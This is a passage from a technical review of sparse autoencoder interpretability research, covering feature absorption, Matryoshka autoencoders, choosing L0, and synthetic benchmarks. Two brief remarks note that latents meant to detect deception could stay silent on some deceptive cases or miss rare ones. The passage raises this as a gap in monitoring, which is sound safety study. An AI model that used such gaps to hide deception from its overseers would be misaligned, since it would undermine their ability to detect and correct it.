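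ReLU's first place is better supported, since its F1 is well ahead at both layers. The size of its lead in accuracy is less clear, because its implied accuracy is 72%, while no autoencoder in the width experiment exceeded 67%.

The sparsity levels are also unusual. Minegishi and colleagues write that TopK typically sets $k$ to half the length of the activation, which is 384 for GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues use a rule like this to set how many dead latents take part in their extra loss, but they often set $k$ itself to 32 on this model, and they found dense solutions from about $k=256$. The TopK run with $k=384$ is in that range, and the ReLU and JumpReLU runs are even denser. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the autoencoders people normally use.

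The run with $k=96$ is outside the dense range and performs close to chance, so TopK may not do well at a normal sparsity.

The test compares only the strongest latents, which could explain that result. Suppose a latent for the word "space" itself fires at strength 5 in every sentence, while a latent for astronomy or one for gaps fires at strength 3, depending on the meaning. The weaker latents would distinguish the two senses, but the test would count every different-meaning pair as a failure. If this were common, we would expect high recall and an accuracy near 50%. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning, and they suggest comparing the whole pattern of latents instead.

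### Depth and attention

Specificity rises from about layer 6 onwards, and it is much higher for autoencoders trained on attention output than for those trained on MLP output or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish meanings.

Attention must play some part, because only attention brings in information from the surrounding words. But specificity is weak evidence of attention's role, since a random autoencoder gets the highest specificity score. The attention autoencoder also has a lower F1 than the others, so its strongest latent may often change between sentences even when the meaning doesn't.

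Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, provide better evidence about depth. They measured how similar MLP neuron activations are for the same word with different meanings and for synonyms, and calculated

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different sense}} - S_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{S_{\text{same word, same sense}} - S_{\text{different word, different sense}}}$$

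where $S$ is the average similarity. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2 small, it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Meaning therefore matters more with depth, but the word itself still matters more than its meaning, even at the end. The same was true in all nine models they tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

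### Latents that respond to the word in any sense

Ait Hou and Hwa also examined all the latents that are regularly active on a word, which avoids the problem of relying on only the strongest one. They took 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of text with hand-labelled senses and chose two clearly different senses of each. They call a latent sense-blind for a word if it fires for both senses and its average activations for the two senses differ by less than half a standard deviation.

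In an autoencoder for GPT-2 small with about 32,000 latents, 18 to 32% of the latents active on a word were sense-blind, depending on the layer. With four times as many latents, the share was 22 to 33%, slightly higher in four of the five layers. These widths are expansion factors of about 43 and 171, so the result fits the finding that gains become small around a factor of 64.

The percentages are rough because there are only about ten sentences per sense. With so few, a latent whose activation doesn't depend on the sense would exceed the threshold by chance more than a quarter of the time. A latent that exceeds the threshold also may not separate the senses cleanly, because a difference of half a standard deviation still leaves a lot of overlap.

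A latent that fires on "bank" in any sense is not necessarily a failure, because it has a clear meaning, the word itself, and the model must represent the word somewhere. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that such latents are monosemantic for a word, though not for a concept.

Their main example is harder to explain this way. Latent 5132 at layer 8 is sense-blind for 232 of the words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. These words have no form in common, although they think the latent represents the form of words. The latent looks more like one of the dense latents that Gao and colleagues found at the same layer. The average word has only 2.7 sense-blind latents at this layer, so this latent accounts for about a fifth of the sense-blind cases.

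Other latents do merge senses that the model keeps apart. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large and found one latent for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too". Levinson then trained another autoencoder alongside a small helper network, which learns to rebuild the autoencoder's decoder columns from 1,800 shared directions. Training penalizes the autoencoder for every column that the helper can rebuild easily, which discourages columns that are mixtures of those directions. The new autoencoder has separate latents for the two uses of "too". The same method separated the food and web senses of "cookies" in Gemma 2 9B. On GPT-2 large, the method raised reconstruction error by 9%.

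Levinson searched for latents that had split, so these cases don't show how common merging is. But a merged latent can get a higher automatic explanation score than the latents that replace it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original "too" latent scored 0.73, while its replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. This is probably because latents that fire on a single word are the easiest to explain, as in the shuffled one-layer transformer.

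A sense may also correspond to several features. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks down the score that a model gives an output word into contributions from individual features. For each sense of a word, it selects the eight features that best distinguish that sense from the others. Adding up their contributions identified the right sense in new sentences 80 to 92% of the time, depending on the model. These features explain output scores, so the result may not carry over to autoencoders trained on activations. If it does, looking for a single latent per sense will miss distinctions that are clear from several latents together.

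## First-letter features: latents that miss cases of their own concept

People can disagree about where one word sense ends and another begins, so it is often unclear which latent an autoencoder should have found. Spelling leaves no such doubt, because a computer can look up the first letter of every token. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used first letters to test how completely a latent covers its concept. They found latents that look like clean detectors for a letter but stay silent on some tokens that start with it, because more specific latents carry the information instead. They call this feature absorption. (The published version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.)

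### Finding a latent for each letter

A language model receives each token as a single unit, so it has to learn how tokens are spelled. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T, followed by a new word without its letter. The model is good at naming the first letter of both short and long tokens. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the new word.

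They then trained a probe for each letter, a logistic regression on the whole activation with the correct first letters as labels. The probes identify the tokens whose first letter can be read from the activation, and the weights of the S probe give a direction for "starts with S". The S latent is the one whose encoder row is most similar to that direction. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly more similar to the probe's direction than the rest.

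None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, identified first letters as well as the probes did. At a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many tokens that began with their letter. At a high L0, they missed fewer of these tokens but also fired on tokens that began with other letters. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though it varied from letter to letter.

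### The S latent and the word "short"

In a layer 3 autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085 also carries the missing information. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

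To test whether the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the logit for S fell relative to the average for the other 25 letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent's effect came close to 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's contribution and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So the model was relying on the "starts with S" part of this latent and not on the rest of what it represents about "short".

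People usually inspect a latent by reading texts on which it fires. They would probably miss the problem with latent 6510 this way, because the gap only shows up in texts on which it doesn't fire.

### Why training rewards the gap

Suppose the model stores "starts with S" as a direction $p$ and "short" as a perpendicular direction $c$, both of length 1. "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is its child, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If each feature has strength 1 when present, the activation is $p$ for an S word such as "snake" and $p + c$ for "short".

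An autoencoder can give each feature its own latent. It can also keep the S latent but replace the "short" latent with one that points along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. Both versions reconstruct both words exactly:

| Word | Version | S latent | "Short" latent | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | Separate | 1 | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| "snake" | Merged | 1 | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| "short" | Separate | 1 | 1 | $2\lambda$ |
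| "short" | Merged | 0 | 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

One merged latent fires in place of two, as with "the" in physics text. But "the" and "physics" also occur apart, so a latent for their combination takes up extra room in the dictionary. Here the child never occurs without its parent, so the merged latent replaces the child's own latent and takes up no extra room. The encoder can also keep the S latent from firing on "short". If that latent's encoder row is $p - c$, its dot product is 1 with "snake" and 0 with "short".

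TopK has no L1 penalty, but it still rewards merging. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "short" takes up two of the $k$ places if the latents are separate and one if they are merged. The autoencoder can use the freed place to reconstruct something else.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four artificial features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, each had its own latent. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate if the child was present. A larger example with BatchTopK gave the same result.

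Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength was allowed to vary, its latent still fired alongside the child's, but only weakly. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent had a value of 1.27 and the parent's 0.22, a total of 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not fire. In another run, the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its appearances. Absorption was weaker in that run, and the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 when both features were present.

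### How often it happens

Before measuring absorption, Chanin and colleagues had to rule out harmless splits, in which several latents together cover a letter well. One autoencoder, for example, has separate latents for capital and lowercase L. The researchers trained probes on a growing number of latents and counted each added latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

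They then looked at tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's latents are silent. Such a token counts as absorbed if removing one particular latent hurts the model's answer far more than removing any other. The lead has to be at least 1.0 on the logit measure, and the latent's cosine similarity with the probe has to be above 0.025. The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly as having the letter}}$$

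This measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the first-letter information to the position where the model gives its answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect.

Every autoencoder tested had some absorption, including L1 and TopK autoencoders trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. Both trends make sense, because a narrow dictionary may have no latent for "short" that could absorb the first-letter feature, and using one fewer latent helps more when L0 is low.

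*SAEBench* found the same trends with a broader version of the measure, which includes partial and shared absorption. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse for all seven of its autoencoder designs, though only slightly for one. All widths had the same number of training tokens, so the widest autoencoders may have been the least fully trained, which could account for some of the trend.

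*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trend with width using autoencoders of several sizes, trained on a small language model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000, a latent still fires on female words, but not on "Lily", because that name now has its own latent. More width therefore made the general latent less complete, although a general latent that disappears at one width can reappear at a larger one.

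### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss so that absorption no longer pays. They put the latents in a fixed order and train the autoencoder to reconstruct the activation several times, each time with a longer part of the list:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is Gao and colleagues' extra loss for dead latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the values of $m$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The method is named after Russian dolls because each larger dictionary contains the smaller ones.

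Suppose that the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is in the last group. The first four reconstructions then cannot use the "short" latent. If the S latent fires on "short", each of them misses only $c$ and has a squared error of 1. If it does not fire, each misses $p + c$ and has a squared error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the loss, a large increase compared with the benefit of freeing one place among the active latents.

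This works only if the parent comes in an earlier group than the child. Two latents in the same group take part in the same reconstructions, so one can still absorb the other's feature without making any reconstruction worse. The experiments fit this explanation. Using three groups instead of five increased absorption. Using ten reduced it slightly, but the reconstructions did more damage to the model's predictions.

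With 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active, Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with ordinary BatchTopK:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training also took about 50% longer. Some loss of explained variance is expected, because absorption helps an ordinary autoencoder get a low error from few latents. Bussmann and colleagues tested this trade-off by giving less weight to the smaller dictionaries. The damage to the model's predictions fell to about the level of BatchTopK, but absorption increased. So an autoencoder that reconstructs slightly better than another at the same L0 may just have more gaps in its general latents.

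Matryoshka, the seventh design in SAEBench, is the one whose absorption barely increased with width. It was also ahead on several other tests at normal sparsity, but often not at an L0 above 200. Google used a version of the Matryoshka loss for its newer Gemma 3 autoencoders, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. However, the method may mix correlated features, as narrow autoencoders tend to do, because its first groups are small dictionaries. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes this problem.

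### Remedies from 2026

Jin and colleagues trace absorption to the fact that ordinary training scores sparsity separately for each activation. Nothing encourages the autoencoder to use the same latent for the same concept every time. Their fix is a penalty on each latent's values across a whole batch. For latents $i$ and $j$, it is proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

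where $Z_i$ lists the values of latent $i$ on every token in the batch, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder columns, or zero if it is negative.

In a batch with nine other S words and one "short", the L1 sum is 11 for separate latents and 10.41 for merged ones, so it favours merging. The sum of the two batch norms is $\sqrt{10} + 1 = 4.16$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{9} + \sqrt{2} = 4.41$ for merged ones, so it favours keeping them separate. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ widens this difference, because it is 0 when the columns are perpendicular and 0.5 for the merged pair. Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only between each latent and its nearest neighbour, because applying it to all pairs badly damaged reconstruction.

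On Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced absorption compared with plain BatchTopK and did no extra damage to the model's predictions. Matryoshka autoencoders had even less absorption but worse reconstructions. The mathematical argument for the penalty depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs tested. The penalty could also suppress distinct features that point in similar directions.

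*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training data instead, using masking to break up patterns of words that occur together. This consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The result fits the artificial example in which absorption weakened once the child feature sometimes appeared without its parent. *Tree SAE* (2026) aims to make autoencoders learn the hierarchy of general and specific features.

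None of this has eliminated the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs on artificial data with known parent and child features. The Matryoshka design learned the best latents, but no design recovered the features perfectly.

### When a latent is silent

When a latent doesn't activate, that is only weak evidence that its concept is absent. Latent 6510 doesn't activate on "short", but the model's internal activation still contains the information that the word starts with S, and the model uses it to answer. Chanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about latents for bias or deception. If a common kind of deception has its own latent, a general deception latent could fail to activate on exactly those cases and still look reliable on everything else.

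The gaps also matter for changing a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's real first letter and switched on the one for another letter. With the best autoencoders, this often made the model give the new letter, but the averages include words where the edit worked completely and words where it had no effect. The edits worked better in autoencoders with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000.

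But a latent can miss tokens for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a TopK autoencoder with about 4,000 latents whose S latent misses 23% of the S tokens. Across autoencoders, the share of tokens that a letter's latent misses correlates at only 0.15 with the absorption rate. Among Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly but the letter's latent missed, another latent had absorbed only 1 of 84 with the prefix "ber-" and 6 of 243 with "meN-". The model seems to represent the first letter of these verbs only weakly, so it's partly correct for the latent not to fire.

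Filling the gaps by adding more latents to the description is hard. In the same study, each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the letter's latent missed, so a single letter might need dozens of them. A better check may be to measure how far the whole reconstruction points along the general latent's decoder column. In the example with "snake" and "short", the S latent's column is still exactly $p$, and both reconstructions contain $p$ at strength 1. But this measurement also picks up interference from features in similar directions, which the encoder is supposed to filter out.

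First letters may also be an unusually bad case, because thousands of words start with the same letter, and a latent for any of those words could absorb the letter feature. A concept with only a few common subtypes has fewer latents that could absorb it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, but most measurements so far are about spelling.

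## Artificial data with known features: how many latents should be active?

The first-letter tests compare latents with a probe, which only estimates the direction the model uses. Artificial activations remove this uncertainty because researchers choose the feature directions themselves. They also decide how often and how strongly each feature is active, and add up the active ones to get each activation. They train an autoencoder on millions of these sums and compare its decoder columns with the directions they chose.

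*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) seems to have been the first test of a sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features. The autoencoder had a single hidden layer and an L1 penalty. According to a later replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, the method worked on artificial data but worked poorly on real models. Success on artificial data is therefore only weak evidence that a method will work on real models, but failure is more informative because the data have exactly the structure that sparse autoencoders assume.

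### Scoring recovery

The simplest score finds the closest decoder column for each true feature and averages the cosine similarities:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(f_i, w_j)$$

Here $f_i$ is one of the $N$ true directions and $w_j$ is a decoder column. *Minor sparse coding update* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge) used this "mean max cosine similarity" to compare autoencoders with many widths and L1 penalties.

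A weakness of this score is that it can match one latent to several features. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and two latents, one pointing halfway between the features and the other perpendicular to both. Each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its closest latent, so the score is 0.71, although neither feature has a latent of its own.

One-to-one matching avoids this by pairing each feature with a different latent, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. In the example, one pair gets 0.71 and the other gets 0, for an average of 0.35. If there are fewer latents than features, the average covers only the matched pairs, so the unmatched features don't lower a narrow dictionary's score.

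Both scores use only the decoder columns. A latent can have the right column and still fire at the wrong times, as in absorption, so some studies also measure how well each latent detects its best-matching feature.

### Setting L0 to 5, 11 and 18

Gao and colleagues, like most researchers, treated L0 as a trade-off between simple descriptions and low reconstruction error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026; preprint August 2025) asked whether L0 also has a correct value. In artificial data, the obvious candidate is the true L0, the average number of features that are really active.

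The main experiment uses 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features and a true L0 of 11. It compares BatchTopK autoencoders trained with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. With L0 at 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were especially bad. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

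With five active latents, training favours the wrong dictionary, so the failure at 5 was not just a matter of training getting stuck. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder with the true directions and limited it to five active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one.

A two-feature example from the same paper shows why. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of activations and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1. The remaining 20% contain neither feature. Only one latent may fire at a time, although the true L0 is 1.2. The second latent is fixed at feature 2, and the first is either feature 1 or a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 and 0.4 parts feature 2, rescaled to length 1.

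| Activation | Share | Error with the correct latent | Error with the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The correct latent rebuilds feature 1 perfectly but leaves out feature 2 whenever both occur. The mixed latent is slightly wrong whenever feature 1 occurs, but it never misses a whole feature. Since squared error penalizes large misses much more than small ones, the mixed latent has the lower error. Keeping the first latent at feature 1 and making the second an equal mixture of both features reduces the error to zero. This is the same merging that produced the latent for "short".

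### Positive and negative mixtures

Correlations between features affect which features a latent mixes together. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features with a true L0 of 2, where one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. They started an autoencoder from the correct dictionary and lowered L0 slightly, to 1.8. The latents for the four features each gained a small positive component of the fifth, but nothing from one another. When the correlation was negative, each latent gained a small negative component instead. With no correlation, the latents did not mix features. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

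Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering a model with such a latent would also push it away from Harry Potter, which may not correspond to anything meaningful.

They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. But the proof doesn't fully explain these results, because it covers autoencoders without biases. In those, adding a small positive amount of another feature to a latent reduces the error whenever the two features occur together and only one gets a latent, so uncorrelated features should mix too. In the experiment they didn't, probably because the autoencoder has a decoder bias, which can add the average amount of every feature to every reconstruction.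 The latents then have to capture only departures from the average, which depend on correlation. *Feature Hedging* (2025) contains some evidence for this. When a second, independent feature had no latent, the decoder bias learned its direction, at a strength equal to the probability that the feature was active.

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the method with the lower curve. These results show that, below the true L0, this comparison favors a corrupted dictionary over the correct one. Gao and colleagues used such plots to compare TopK with ReLU, though they also had other evidence for TopK.

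### Why too many active latents also cause trouble

When L0 is too high, an autoencoder can miss the true features for a different reason. Once every active feature has a latent, the error is close to zero, and the spare latents allow other dictionaries to do equally well. In the earlier example with citations, HTTP requests and Korean, a dictionary pointing right, left, up and down needed two latents to rebuild Korean, so it fails if only one can be active. If two can be active, it rebuilds every activation exactly, and TopK has no L1 penalty that would favour the true directions.

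So a low L0 pushes training away from the correct dictionary, while a high L0 only stops penalising some incorrect dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with a changing L0 fits this. They started one autoencoder at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to the correct value of 11, and it learned the true features. They started another at 2 and raised it to 11, but many of its latents were still wrong at the end. When the correct L0 is uncertain, it seems safer to start too high.

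### Choosing L0 for a real model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require the true features. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder columns should be less perpendicular to one another. Two columns that each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.09 with each other. They average this over all pairs of the $n$ latents, ignoring signs:

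$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

In the experiment with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0. To apply the method to a real model, one trains autoencoders with different L0 values and plots the average for each.

They did this with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama curve has a clear minimum. One of the Gemma curves is nearly flat over a long range that includes its lowest point, so they recommend looking for the "elbow" just before the curve rises sharply at low L0. The elbow was at an L0 of about 200 on both models. Autoencoders with that L0 also did best on a set of more than 100 probing tasks, each using a few latents.

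An L0 of 200 is far higher than usual. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most public autoencoders with a known L0 have fewer than 100 active latents, and the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 had 32. But 200 may not be high enough for the dense solutions that Gao and colleagues found, which began at about 256 active latents in GPT-2 small, a third of the length of its activations. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so 200 is less than a tenth of their length.

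An L0 of 200 may not be right in every case. The first-letter latents on the same Gemma model worked best with an L0 between 25 and 100. That comparison involved different widths and a different activation rule, but it suggests that the best value depends on the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others at the same time. They think this is why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, performed better than BatchTopK at high L0. They recommend their method, which requires training many autoencoders, mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and only alongside other tests. Their attempt to adjust L0 automatically during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

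### Too few latents in the dictionary

The correct L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. A wider dictionary covers more features, so it should have more latents active. Gao and colleagues kept $k$ at 32 for many of their comparisons between widths. If this result carries over to real models, their widest autoencoders may have been the furthest below the correct L0.

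Even at 7.6, the 25 latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. *Feature Hedging* describes this second kind of mixing, which happens when the dictionary is too narrow.

The simplest case has one latent and two perpendicular features. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of activations and together with feature 2, its child, on 10%. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 every time, for an average squared error of 0.10. The best single direction is feature 1 plus about 0.3 times feature 2, which lowers the error to 0.07. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the child never occurs without its parent, so the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the features are correlated but feature 2 sometimes occurs alone, a latent with positive mixing would also fire on feature 2 alone. A strong enough penalty can therefore prevent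 positive mixing, but it doesn't prevent negative mixing.

Hedging and absorption can affect the same pair of features at different widths. With one latent, hedging mixes a little of the child feature into both the parent's encoder row and its decoder column. With two, the child has its own latent and the parent's decoder column no longer includes the child, but absorption can distort the parent's encoder row. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption.

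This difference can be used to measure hedging on real models. *Feature Hedging* added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training both the original and the enlarged version on the same text. If an old latent had contained parts of the new ones, its decoder column should lose those parts, and absorption wouldn't cause this. The score is how much of the change in the old columns lies along the new columns, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions.

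On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse with 4,096 latents or fewer than with wider dictionaries, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to CSS stylesheets. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link stylesheets. This is only one pair, but one would expect general and specific features like these to mix.

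Hedging is also the drawback of the small first groups in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Giving those groups somewhat less weight in the loss improved several scores on Gemma 2 2B, but is unlikely to remove both hedging and absorption for every feature.

### 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features can be hard to recover even when they are independent. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features and activated them independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. Every autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings were correct. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

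In the first test, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, and BatchTopK recovered only 3. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly as BatchTopK, although all three explained about 67% of the variance.

That level of reconstruction is easy to achieve with so many directions in so few dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the features, the 20 closest to any given activation have an average cosine similarity of about 0.28 with it. Their other components point in different directions and mostly cancel, so the sum of the 20, suitably rescaled, explains about 60% of the activation's variance. The three methods did only slightly better.

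Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies very unequal, as they probably are in real models. The most common features were active on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four methods now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

Counting features this way gives rare and common ones the same weight. If each method had recovered the most common features first, TopK's 43% would include every feature active more than about once in 1,100 activations, and these features account for nearly 99% of all activity. The 7 to 9% recovered by the other methods would account for 50 to 60% of activity, which is still poor, but less so than the feature count alone would imply. But an unusual kind of deception might well be a rare feature, and a method that recovers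 only common features would miss it.

It is unclear why TopK did so much better than BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the number of active features varied between activations, which should suit BatchTopK, and BatchTopK recovered all 50 features in *Sparse but Wrong* when L0 was correct. Korznikov and colleagues also suspect that the advantage comes from the simplified data, because TopK didn't stand out when they compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on real models.

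### 16,384 features with hierarchy and correlation

For their benchmark SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the data more like what they expect in a language model. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" only if "animal" is. Features directly below the same parent cannot be active together, and a child is more strongly active when its parent is. Features also have weaker random correlations with one another.

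The standard test uses only 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders probably have fewer latents than the model has features. Some hedging is therefore unavoidable with current training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider hedging part of the problem a good method should solve.

They trained five kinds of autoencoder with L0 values from 15 to 45:

| Method | Reconstruction | Match with true directions | Detection of true features |
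|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best | Best, with an F1 of about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK | Middling | Middling | Middling |
| JumpReLU | Middling | Middling | Middling |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor | Poor |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Not among the best | Not among the best | Not among the best |

Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these features, but no autoencoder made full use of it. At higher L0, latents missed fewer cases of their feature but also fired more often when it was absent.

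Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time. It takes the decoder column that best fits the activation, subtracts that column's contribution, and then looks for the best fit to what is left. To test the role of superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stored the same features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. The other methods then explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more, even as its latents matched the true features less well.

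The random directions in the previous example suggest how this can happen. With fewer dimensions, it is easier to find a column that points roughly towards the remaining error by chance. Matching pursuit can look for such a column at every step, whereas an ordinary encoder chooses all its latents at once.

### Why the two tests rank methods differently

Matryoshka is the best method in one test and among the worst in the other. The data differ in several ways that could matter:

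| | Independent features | Hierarchy and correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Average number of active features | 20 | 34 |
| Rarest features (with unequal frequencies) | About 1 in 316,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Typical overlap with the most similar feature | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Typical noise when reading a feature of strength 1 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

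The noise in the last row is roughly the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions. In the first data set, where the noise is 0.45, only 20 features are present, but about 40 absent ones look at least as strong as a feature present at strength 1. Even an encoder with the correct directions would therefore choose many wrong latents. With noise of 0.21, absent features almost never look that strong. The first test mostly measures whether a method can find directions despite severe interference, while the second measures how it copes with related features and a dictionary that is too narrow.

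Matryoshka has an advantage in the second test because it was designed for parent and child features. Independent features have no parents, so its early groups bring only the disadvantages of a narrow dictionary. The second test should also be easier for every method because it has no rare features.

But the data can't be the whole explanation. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four methods on the SynthSAEBench data, and Matryoshka still came last:

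| Method | Explained variance, $k=20$ | MMCS, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | MMCS, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka's last place contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, but plain TopK's first place doesn't, because they didn't test it. The different scoring methods could explain some of this, but Matryoshka also had the best decoder columns in the original benchmark. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted the loss for dead latents to Matryoshka and found that this version worked better.

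The dictionary widths may also have differed. With only 4,096 latents for 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, an average over all features can't get much above 0.5, because most features have to share a latent. TopK's 0.83 therefore implies either a wider dictionary or an average over latents instead of features.

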